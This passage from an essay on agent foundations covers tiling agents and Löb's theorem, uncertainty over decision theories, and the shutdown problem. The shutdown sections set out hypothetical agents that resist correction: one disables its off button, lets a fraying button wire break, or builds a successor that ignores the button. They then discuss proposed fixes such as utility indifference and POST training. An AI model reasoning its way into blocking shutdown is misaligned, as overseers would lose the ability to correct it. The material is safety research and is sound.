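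The loss of logical strength may matter little at the dam, since few facts about floods depend on the difference between T₉₉ and T₁₀₀. Running out of levels matters more. As long as the levels last, each agent has a proof that its successor will respect the same standard of safety, provided the axioms are true. Once they run out, the AI has to keep its current design, even if that design has faults.

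### The procrastination paradox

An endless series of successors would seem to need an endless series of theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable. Such theories have a fault of their own. Suppose somebody has to replace a worn valve in the dam, and any day will do. A new agent takes over every morning. If its theory proves that some later agent will replace the valve, it leaves the valve alone. Otherwise it replaces the valve. Today's agent can reason as follows:

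1. Tomorrow's agent will either replace the valve or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the valve alone, its theory has proved that a later agent will replace it.
3. Its theory is reliable, so a later agent really will.
4. In both cases, an agent replaces the valve after today, so today's agent can leave it alone.

Every agent has the same proof, so the valve stays in place forever. Yudkowsky described this procrastination paradox in 2013, using the example of a button that an agent has to press once. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved a general theorem behind it. If each theory in an endless series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is reliable, then none of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers. The theories may still be free of contradictions, because each proves only that the replacement will happen on some later day, without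 specifying which day.

All the agents at the dam have the same goal, and each passes it on unchanged. So a proof that an AI's successors will keep its goal does not guarantee that any of them will achieve it.

### Leaving a number unspecified

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a set level. Parametric polymorphism is a method of this kind. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works for any type of data.

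In a simple version, T contains a symbol κ for a whole number that nobody specifies. T also has a weakened axiom of trust, in which P(κ) is any statement about κ:

If κ is greater than 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.

The agent performs an act only if T proves that there will be no flood for κ days, including today. A successor with the same theory and rule takes over tomorrow.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
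2. If κ is greater than 0, the agent proves directly that its own act causes no flood today.
3. Tomorrow, the successor will act only if T proves that there will be no flood for κ days from then. By the axiom of trust, there will be none for κ − 1 days from then.
4. Together, these give κ days without a flood, counting today.

The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly the same theory, and so can every later agent. The theory is also true for every value of κ. The new axiom is trivially true when κ is 0. If everything T proves is true when κ is 5, then the axiom is true when κ is 6, and so on. A proof about κ days is therefore correct for any number of days.

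The method also avoids the procrastination paradox. To leave the valve alone, the agent would have to prove that a later agent will replace it within the next κ days. This is false when κ is 0, and T proves only what is true for every κ, so there is no such proof. The agent therefore replaces the valve itself, even if its successor would be much better at the job, which is a drawback of the method. Although an agent can indefinitely pass on a duty to avoid harm, it cannot hand over a task that has no deadline. If the task has a deadline, the agent can wait, because it needs to prove only that the valve will be replaced in time if κ is at least the number of days left.

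Nothing at the dam corresponds to κ, and it's unclear why a sensible agent should reason about an unspecified number of days. T can prove its own consistency only by assuming that κ is greater than 0, which it cannot prove. Parametric polymorphism shows that an endless line of agents can preserve a standard of safety, but it does not explain why an agent is justified in trusting its own reasoning.

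### Probabilities instead of proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is never completely certain of anything might therefore trust a successor that reasons the same way.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz looked for a way to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. They proposed a reflection principle under which, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the sentence "this probability lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. They proved that some assignment satisfies the principle.

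The words "strictly between" prevent a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If its probability were less than 1, then by the principle the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make the probability 1. So G has probability 1, and G is false. The agent is certain that its probability for G is below 1, and also certain that it is above 0.99, 0.999 and every other fraction less than 1. Its belief about its own probability for G is therefore wrong, but by less than any positive amount.

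This small error resembles the valve case, in which each theory implied that the day would come but ruled out every particular day. Fallenstein argued in 2014 that agents using probabilistic reflection can procrastinate too. Demski and colleagues add that the system is not computationally feasible. The theorem shows that an agent's beliefs can include a high degree of trust in those same beliefs, but it provides no rule for acting and does not address what the agent's successors will want.

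Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors, market-like reasoners that can in principle run on a computer and have a form of self-trust. Suppose an inductor gives equal chances to the price of a sentence being 90 cents or 30 cents in a month. Its price today should be close to 60 cents. If it kept charging 50 cents in such cases, a trader could buy now, sell a month later and gain 10 cents on average. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger property for the long run. When the inductor considers only the cases in which its later price will be above 95 cents, it already values the sentence at about 95 cents or more in those cases.

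The inductor avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because it never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. It also learns to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function of time.

The property covers an algorithm's trust in the same algorithm given more time to compute. An AI that redesigned its reasoning would be trusting a different algorithm, so the theorem would not apply. The property also covers beliefs but not goals, so a successor could forecast floods very well and still want one to happen.

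### Trusting a decision rule

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages. They sketch several theorems for updateless decision theory, in which the agent maximizes expected utility without proving anything about its successors.

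The first theorem is about the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. In the model, an agent can fake any self-modification in a way that looks identical from outside, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some fairness assumption like this is necessary, because a world could otherwise give agents lower utility merely for staying as they are.

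Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation and has no later self to trust. The agent would also gain nothing from modifying itself, since it could already do whatever an improved version could do. A real AI would rewrite itself to find actions it cannot find now.

Wei Dai's first version of UDT is closer to that situation, because it chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability r, red is worth 5r dollars and green 10 × (1 − r) dollars, so it presses red whenever r is above ⅔. An agent that expects this will want to rewrite itself,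 so a theorem about trust has to assume that such situations do not occur.

The strongest theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers changes to a single response. At the dam, such a change might force the AI's later self to open one gate if the river rises by two metres.

1. By a fairness assumption, forcing this response is worth the same as being an agent that would respond this way anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best response available.
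3. The agent assumes that whatever its own decision rule picks will be worth at least as much as the best response.
4. It knows that it will follow its decision rule, so leaving itself alone is at least as good as the modification.

The agent knows its rule but need not know which act the rule will pick, so this is a case of Vingean reflection. Most of the difficulty is in step 3. Demski and colleagues compare this step to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent be wrong by an amount ε at this step. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so a modification can look better than no modification by at most ε. For trust to last, learning would still have to remove the error.

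The theorem does not cover a rewrite of the AI's whole algorithm, which would change an unlimited number of responses. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this restriction but not to remove it, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. Their model also assumes that modifications always work as intended. The theorem therefore shows that an agent of this kind has no motive to abandon its goals, but it does not rule out a botched rewrite or goals that were wrong from the start.

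Demski and colleagues would like to make the theorems more realistic by basing them on logical induction. They first need an agent that knows when to act on its own calculations, and they describe how it might behave with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and the prize on tails is $100. The coin may be biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega's prediction averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay as it would with a fair coin.

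This is hard to apply to calculations, because an agent that is only thinking does not receive observations in the usual sense. One could treat its complete list of current beliefs as the observation, but a sentence that states all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished fix. Demski and Martín Soto had also tried to combine UDT with logical induction in 2023. *Understanding Trust* calls the resulting version of UDT "not a very good one", and the work did not lead to a tiling theorem.

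### Judging a successor by its record

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to agents based on logical proof, arguing that real AI systems will probably not wait for proofs, since the recent success of AI came from statistical learning. On this view, an AI will test a proposed successor and accept some risk, much as people do with a new drug. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, accepting that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor and settling for approximate trust over a limited period.

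The same paper cites a second obstacle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adapts this kind of argument to agents that accept only the modifications they have verified. Rice's theorem is less troubling for a cautious AI than the Löbian obstacle, because the AI can reject whatever it fails to verify and still make many improvements. The Löbian obstacle prevents it from approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

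Testing has limits too. To be 95% confident that a modification goes wrong less than once in a billion times, an AI would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. It would also need a reliable measure of failure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes how a system's true performance can fall when it uses a proxy for its objective to guide its self-improvement, even if its goals never change.

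Abram Demski replies to the objection by questioning what the tests are evidence of. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research at a training programme for AI safety, grants that nobody can prove absolute safety from no assumptions. But it argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that intelligent agents can break empirical patterns that would otherwise be robust. A thousand well-managed storms are good evidence about a mechanical gate, but weaker evidence about a program that can tell a simulated storm from a real one. Anyone who relies on the record is assuming that the program will behave the same way after it takes over. Demski wants to know when one learner with limited computing power should come to trust another, and statistics alone does not answer that.

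This reply shows that testing leaves a question open, but not that theorems about ideal agents will answer it. Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, so an AI that only weighs evidence may never face the obstacle in its original form. It will still have to estimate how good its successor's choices will be, a step that *Understanding Trust* has to assume.

Mistakes in that estimate can accumulate. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present goals. In 2020 Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed that this result fails for agents of limited rationality, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially and whose goals can gradually drift. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, considers systems in which a language model revises the procedure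 that selects further revisions. The new procedure may rank revisions differently or accept changes that the old one would have rejected, so the designers have to check every earlier guarantee again. The survey leaves open how such guarantees could persist over a long series of updates.

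## An agent unsure which decision theory is right

An AI needs a decision theory to evaluate a successor, but it may not know which theory is correct. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to CDT and 10% to EDT. Following CDT because it is likelier would mean ignoring the 10% chance that EDT is correct, and few people treat ordinary uncertainty that way. For example, a driver who is 90% sure that a bridge will hold does not cross it to save a minute.

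In *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill (writing as wdmacaskill, 2013) proposes treating decision theories in the same way as possible states of the world. The agent evaluates each act under each theory and averages the results, weighting each theory by the probability that it is correct.

For example, an agent that wants to save as many lives as possible faces a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in the boxes. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure. The opaque box holds two doses if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth one more life than taking only the opaque box. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth one more life, because an agent that does so saves two people instead of one. The difference is one life under either theory, so an agent that is 90% sure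 of CDT takes both boxes.

Now suppose that 1,000 agents in distant places, including this one, face the same choice and all reason alike. If this agent takes one box, that is evidence that all of them do. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth 1,000 lives more. Under CDT it is still worth one life less, because the agent has no effect on the others. The weighted gain from taking one box is:

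0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 1 = 99.1 lives

The agent takes one box although it thinks CDT is very probably right. It would do so for any probability of EDT above 1/1,001.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that altruistic people are in much the same position. In their version, the opaque box may hold ten doses and the predictor is right 99% of the time. For a lone agent, EDT values taking one box at 9.9 lives and taking both at 1.1, so 8.8 lives are at stake under EDT, compared with one under CDT. An agent with 10% credence in EDT would take both boxes, because 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 is less than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One perfect twin elsewhere in the universe would double the stakes under EDT and reverse the decision.

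The other agents need not be twins. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 agents would be enough even if EDT has a probability of only 1% and taking one box makes it just 1% more likely that each of the others does the same. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, and they think some of those people will probably approach Newcomblike problems similarly. The argument works equally well for someone unsure whether CDT or FDT is right, since FDT also takes account of agents who choose alike. It does not work for a selfish agent, who gains nothing when distant strangers get their medicine.

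One of their arguments for weighing theories uses the example of a $5 book from the year 10,000 containing a proof of the correct decision theory that would convince anyone. A person about to choose between the boxes of medicine would surely buy it. Yet if EDT is correct, the person would do better to take one box without buying the book, and if CDT is correct, to take both without buying it. Buying the book makes sense only if a person should take account of not knowing which theory is right.

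People's intuitions also seem to depend on the stakes. If the transparent box contains a stick of gum and the opaque one may contain a million doses of the cure, most people would give up the gum. In another case, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque one contains a million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor forecast that the player would take only that box. MacAskill thinks it would clearly be wrong to leave the transparent box behind for the sake of the gum.

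Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that ordinary doubt about the predictor explains the second verdict. He has a point, because if a life is worth a million sticks of gum, EDT itself recommends taking both boxes when the predictor errs more than about once in two trillion cases. His objection does not apply to the first case, because CDT recommends taking the gum however reliable the predictor is.

*Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2016) applies the idea to two cases in which most people's intuitions seem to conflict. They agree with CDT about the smoking lesion but disagree with it about the psychopath button. In the second case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is almost sure that only a psychopath would press it. He would like a world without psychopaths, but not enough to die for it. CDT recommends pressing if he now thinks he is probably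 not a psychopath, since pressing cannot turn him into one. Under EDT, pressing very probably means his own death, so even a small weight on EDT is enough to stop him. In the smoking case, the stakes given earlier were 10 units for CDT and 14 for EDT, so a person who is 90% sure of CDT still smokes.

MacAskill uses this to defend CDT. If a little doubt about CDT explains people's judgments about the cases cited against it, those judgments are weak evidence that it is false. Five years later, "The Evidentialist's Wager" used the same weighing to recommend acting as EDT does. The two conclusions are compatible, since CDT can be probably true and still be outweighed when the stakes are higher under EDT.

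### Whether the stakes are comparable

Weighing decision theories against each other requires a common scale. Ethicists have struggled to find one for moral theories, because a theory about consequences and a theory about duties share no obvious unit. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT both multiply the utilities of outcomes by probabilities and disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved can count the same under both. This argument is convincing for an agent whose utility function comes from outside the decision theories, such as an AI whose designers wrote one into it.

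A critic could object that this scale favours EDT from the start, because distant agents can raise EDT's stakes but never CDT's. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which distant agents lower them. A donor can take one or both of two boxes of money for a good charity. The first holds $10,000. The second holds $20,000 if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that he would leave the first, and nothing otherwise. His evil twin makes the same choice with half the money and gives to an organization that undoes the charity's work, dollar for dollar. EDT's stakes would be $9,600 without the twin, but the twin halves them to $4,800. CDT's stakes remain $10,000.

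The donor's best choice then depends on what other agents exist. If most agents like him tended to do the opposite of what he does, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think this is unlikely unless someone has a particular reason to believe he is unusual. They add that an exact balance between agents who tend to choose as he does and agents who tend to choose the opposite would be a striking coincidence. Still, it is odd that a person's choice between two boxes should depend on how distant strangers tend to choose.

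With 10¹⁶ perfectly matched agents and the two-dose boxes, even a probability of EDT just above one in 10¹⁶ would decide the matter. In an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite totals, any probability above zero would be enough. Yudkowsky asked whether this makes an agent vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody gets his way by claiming, implausibly, that the stakes are enormous. MacAskill replied that every method of weighing theories has this problem, and that anyone who solves it for ordinary decisions by limiting how much large stakes can count should apply the same limit here. Such a limit might also stop the Wager, depending on where the agent sets it.

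### A rule for choosing the rule

Taking a weighted average is itself a decision rule, and the agent may doubt that rule too. A rival rule, My Favourite Theory, says to follow whichever theory the agent finds most probable. To choose between the two rules, the agent needs a third, which it can also doubt. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, replying to MacAskill's outline, mentioned that he had just published a paper on the same topic, about how to act when one is also unsure which rule for handling uncertainty is right.

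An agent that is unsure at every level which rule to use can still reach an answer. In the earlier case with 1,000 agents, taking one box is worth −1 life under CDT and +1,000 under EDT. My Favourite Theory gives −1, and weighing gives 99.1. At the next level, the agent applies the same two rules to these two numbers, and it repeats this at each level above. The table shows the results for two agents, one 60% confident in weighing at every level and the other 60% confident in My Favourite Theory at every level.

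| Level | Agent that leans towards weighing: favourite, weighing | Agent that leans towards the favourite: favourite, weighing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 99.1 | −1, 99.1 |
| 2 | 99.1, 59.1 | −1, 39.0 |
| 3 | 59.1, 75.1 | −1, 15.0 |
| 4 | 75.1, 68.7 | −1, 5.4 |
| Limit | 70.5 | −1 |

The two rules eventually agree for each agent, but the first agent takes one box and the second takes both. So the regress can have a definite result, but here the result depends on which rule the agent favoured at every level, and the calculation doesn't show which one it should have favoured.

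MacAskill accepted in 2013 that there was a regress but argued that it was not vicious. MacAskill and colleagues, more cautiously, call it a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people do stop at some point in daily life, and that the problem is to explain what makes stopping there rational. Someone has to program an AI's stopping point or let the AI find one.

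### Leaving the question to the AI

Designers might avoid all this by building an AI that works out the right decision theory for itself. Eli Tyre asked on Less Wrong why the early Singularity Institute had treated decision theory as something to solve first. The institute expected its first self-improving AI to be full of flaws, which the AI would find and repair, and Tyre didn't see why it couldn't repair a flawed decision theory too.

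One answer in the discussion was that CDT does not repair itself into FDT, as retro blackmail shows. Participants also returned to a 2018 exchange in which Michael Cohen said he was more than 99% confident that a superintelligence with the right goals would turn out well even if it started with CDT. Yudkowsky disagreed, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An agent using a theory like FDT could predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent would foresee this and offer $9.99, keeping a cent. The CDT agent could build a tougher successor, but Yudkowsky argued that the other agent would treat the successor the same way, because it had already worked out from the original program what successor to expect.

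Cohen asked how the other agent would decide which machines counted as successors. If everything built after the first CDT agent counted, so would every AI, since some humans have presumably followed CDT. He also pointed out that the first superintelligence would be safe for humanity only if it could prevent any dangerous rival from arising, and it would then never meet the agent that would exploit it. His first point is a version of the unsolved question of which programs count as the same. The second holds only if one AI gets far ahead of all the others.

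Yudkowsky thought a first AI with a limited task could probably run on CDT, provided that it thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. But he thought its designers should still understand the better theory, so that they knew which of the AI's thoughts to restrict. He compared them to a programmer who chooses a simple sorting method, a choice that is easier to trust if the programmer also understands the complicated one.

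Soares and Fallenstein consider what to do if decision theory proves too hard to formalize before people can build the AI. The AI could try to work out which theory humans would have chosen with more time to think, instead of relying on its own judgement. But designers would still have to trust the theory it started with, and even an agent that uses CDT only temporarily needs a way to pick out its own action and a definition of what counts as an observation. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that delegating the problem to the AI would change the focus of the research without removing the need for it.

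### An AI that can do philosophy

When Wei Dai was developing UDT, he suggested looking for the method people use to come up with such theories, so that an AI would not be stuck with its designers' mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that Dai had found a decision algorithm long before finding an algorithm that finds decision algorithms because the second problem is much harder. He expected that anyone who understood even part of the second problem would find the first one easy. In 2012 he added that philosophical problems do not remain unsolved for lack of computing power. If someone claimed to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time, one would doubt that they knew what they had asked it to compute.

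Dai drew the opposite lesson from the difficulty. His 2013 post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* points out that philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problem, whereas the design of a Friendly AI might permanently fix its makers' answers to several of them. Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page once people had cleared up the confusion. Dai replied that a short answer can be very hard to find. He worried less that Yudkowsky's team would fail than that it would believe a wrong answer. As a warning, he noted that the people who first proposed utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction all missed problems that others later found.

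One reader doubted that anyone had to settle decision theory before building human-level AI. The reader said designers could aim for machines that pursue what people would have wanted if they had thought longer, or that leave people in control and able to choose later. Dai thought that defining "thought longer" was itself a hard philosophical problem. The reader agreed that the question was real but said people would face it with or without machines.

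Dai came to believe that human researchers will not settle decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future, and that AIs will therefore need to be able to find and fix flaws in their own theories. He compares this to factoring a very large number, where looking for a method is easier than searching for the factors by hand. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophers do when they solve a problem and how anyone can tell that they have succeeded. Dai distinguishes two ways to give an AI this ability. Designers could understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, or the AI could use human philosophers as a black box whose workings nobody understands. He guesses that an AI is more likely to correct itself if it starts with a roughly correct approach to philosophy than if it starts with a roughly correct decision theory. His evidence is that humans plausibly have such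 an approach but clearly lack such a decision theory.

He replied to Tyre that he would rather see superhuman computing power go into philosophy than into any particular decision theory. He worried less about an AI settling on CDT than about it making a subtler mistake, such as simulating an opponent for too long and giving that opponent a reason to commit to a greedy demand.

Few people have joined Dai. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how each question led him to a more general one, from science to probability to decision theory to philosophy, and how at least nine in ten of his companions didn't follow him at each step. One commenter replied that the danger from AI was too urgent for such work, that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regularly checking them against reality, and that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai accepts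 the last possibility and wishes more people would study it.

### What a proof could settle

Dai's gloomy history of philosophy leaves out solved problems because, as readers of his 2013 post objected, people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Dai replied that those were mostly problems whose answers anyone could check by going through a proof or running an experiment. The question for decision theory is then what a proof would have to show.

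A theorem can establish that a theory does best by a stated measure, but someone has to choose the measure. Suppose the transparent box holds $970,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $980,000. An agent that is 90% sure of EDT, and weights each theory's advantage by its confidence in that theory, takes both boxes, because EDT's advantage of $10,000 counts for $9,000 and CDT's advantage of $970,000 counts for $97,000. Both sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about how to measure success. The agent has made a mistake if success means the average winnings of people who choose alike, but has chosen correctly if it means getting the most from boxes that are already full or empty.

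In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that "winning" offers very little guidance, because either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as winning, or the term includes an objective that people have no independent reason to share. They think one must also rely on principles that are not based on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

Mathematics can still rule out some decision theories by showing that a theory contradicts itself, that an agent using it wastes money by the theory's own standard, or that such an agent would want to replace it. But more than one theory can pass that last test, including the one a CDT agent would adopt for itself, which is still vulnerable to retro blackmail. In the discussion that Tyre began, one participant suggested that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, so intelligent agents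 need not converge on the same one. Another expected agents to fall into a few groups, as people who start from different prior probabilities do.

If there is no single right answer, people cannot rely on a more intelligent AI to find one. A reader of Dai's 2023 post thought this made the work more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of settling such questions they endorse before handing the questions to such an AI.

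## An agent that should let itself be switched off

Designers who discover that they gave an AI the wrong decision theory or goal will want to correct it or switch it off. The AI may have a reason to stop them. Suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility by finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first. There is a 20% chance that someone will press the off button before the agent finishes, and the agent can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 1.

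Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that maximizes expected utility disables the button. It would give up any amount of utility below 2 to do so, even though its utility function has no term for survival. If the task were worth 100, it would give up as much as 20. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to most tasks, so Omohundro and Bostrom counted self-preservation as a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps an agent achieve a wide range of other goals.

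In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent without this fault. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive them, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve their ability to correct it as it evolves. Thornley formulates the shutdown problem more narrowly, as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out an agent that does nothing.

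### Compensating the agent

Armstrong's 2010 proposal, utility indifference, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutdown is always worth exactly as much as carrying on. In the example, the agent gets 10 if it finishes and also 10 if someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent doesn't disable it.

Soares and his co-authors found that such an agent behaves as if nobody could ever press the button. If the wire to the button is fraying and repairing it would lower the agent's utility from 10 to 9.9, the agent lets it break. If the agent builds a successor, and building one that obeys the button would yield slightly less utility than building one that ignores it, the agent builds the one that ignores it. It also has no reason to prepare for a safe stop, for example by closing a valve before someone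 cuts its power.

The compensation also has to be exact. If it were 11, the agent could get 11 by pressing the button itself, compared with 10.2 for leaving it alone. If it were 9, leaving the button alone would be worth 9.8, and the agent would disable it whenever doing so used up less than 0.2.

### Two theorems about preferences

Soares and his co-authors proved that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One condition is complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. An agent that maximizes expected utility always has complete preferences.

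In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version. His agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. He assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It likes a gamble better when the better prize becomes more likely.
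- Shifting probability between two prizes it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose at the next step.
- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press. If it prefers the outcome it expects with a press, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

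Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate Thornley's other result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent values stopping now exactly as much as continuing and earning $100. It then prefers continuing if it would earn $101 and stopping if it would earn only $99. Almost any change in its prospects breaks the tie, which is also why utility indifference needs such exact compensation.

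A designer can use the theorems as a list of conditions, at least one of which a safe and useful agent has to break.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. For example, an agent that collects coins would prefer a short life with two coins to a short life with one, and a long life with three coins to a long life with two. But it would have no preference between any short life and any long one, even if a thousand coins were added to the long one. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

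Incomplete preferences can lead an agent into bad trades. It might swap a long life with three coins for a short life with two, and then swap that for a long life with two. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

In the real world, almost every act leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley derives a rule for these cases, called Neutrality+, from POST and some further conditions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it for two options, X and Y, that give some probability to the same finite set of lengths. The agent chooses X if

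Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l, and each sum runs over all lengths. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. In the opening example, suppose disabling the button still leaves a 1% chance that someone switches the agent off another way.

| | Utility if it stops early | Utility if it finishes | Sum | Expected utility |
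|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Disable the button | −1 | 9 | 8 | 8.9 |

An ordinary maximizer disables the shutdown button. Thornley's agent leaves it alone because it acts as if it could not affect when it will stop, even though it could. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's boxes also treats the probabilities of what they contain as fixed, but it does so because it really cannot change the contents.

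The step from POST to this rule assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) say that an agent that did so would be like a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then spends money to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour but call the argument somewhat speculative. They also assume that resisting shutdown always requires the agent to give something up.

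Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose an agent has one chance in a thousand of running for another year and will otherwise stop tonight. Today it can either do a job that is worth 3 whether or not it stops, or make preparations that are worth 10 if it runs for the year and nothing if it stops. The agent adds each option's value if it stops to its value if it runs, so the job scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the preparations score 0 + 10 = 10. It therefore prepares, although the expected utility of the job is 3 and that of the preparations is 0.01.

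The agent also has no more reason than Armstrong's to repair a fraying wire, since a penalty of 0.1 for the repair lowers its total from 10 to 9.8. Its designers would have to make it prefer a working button when it compares lives of the same length.

### Training for random choice

The shutdown problem is a good test of whether formal decision theory can produce a design requirement for trained systems. Nobody can run proof-based UDT or a reflective oracle, but POST describes behaviour that developers can reward and measure in an ordinary neural network. The theory predicts that a network trained to choose at random between earlier and later shutdown will not give anything up to avoid shutdown, and experimenters can test this prediction.

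In the training method, an agent plays the same small puzzle many times and cannot remember earlier rounds. In round i, it receives this reward for collecting a coin of value c:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a life of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a life of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long life and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would gain by alternating, but it cannot remember its last choice. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in the life it gets.

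They first tried this on a simple learning program in one grid of squares. The agent had four moves, or eight if it stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The extra moves let it reach a coin worth 3, while the best coin it could reach without them was worth 2. After 131,072 rounds, agents with a conventional reward nearly always pressed the button, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time. Neutrality, which measures how randomly the agent chooses the length of its life and has a maximum of 1 here, was 0.99 for the new agents and 0.20 for the conventional ones. Usefulness, the share of available coins that the agent collects given the length it chose, was 0.90 for the new agents and 0.94 for the conventional ones.

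Cullen and colleagues used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the puzzle and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

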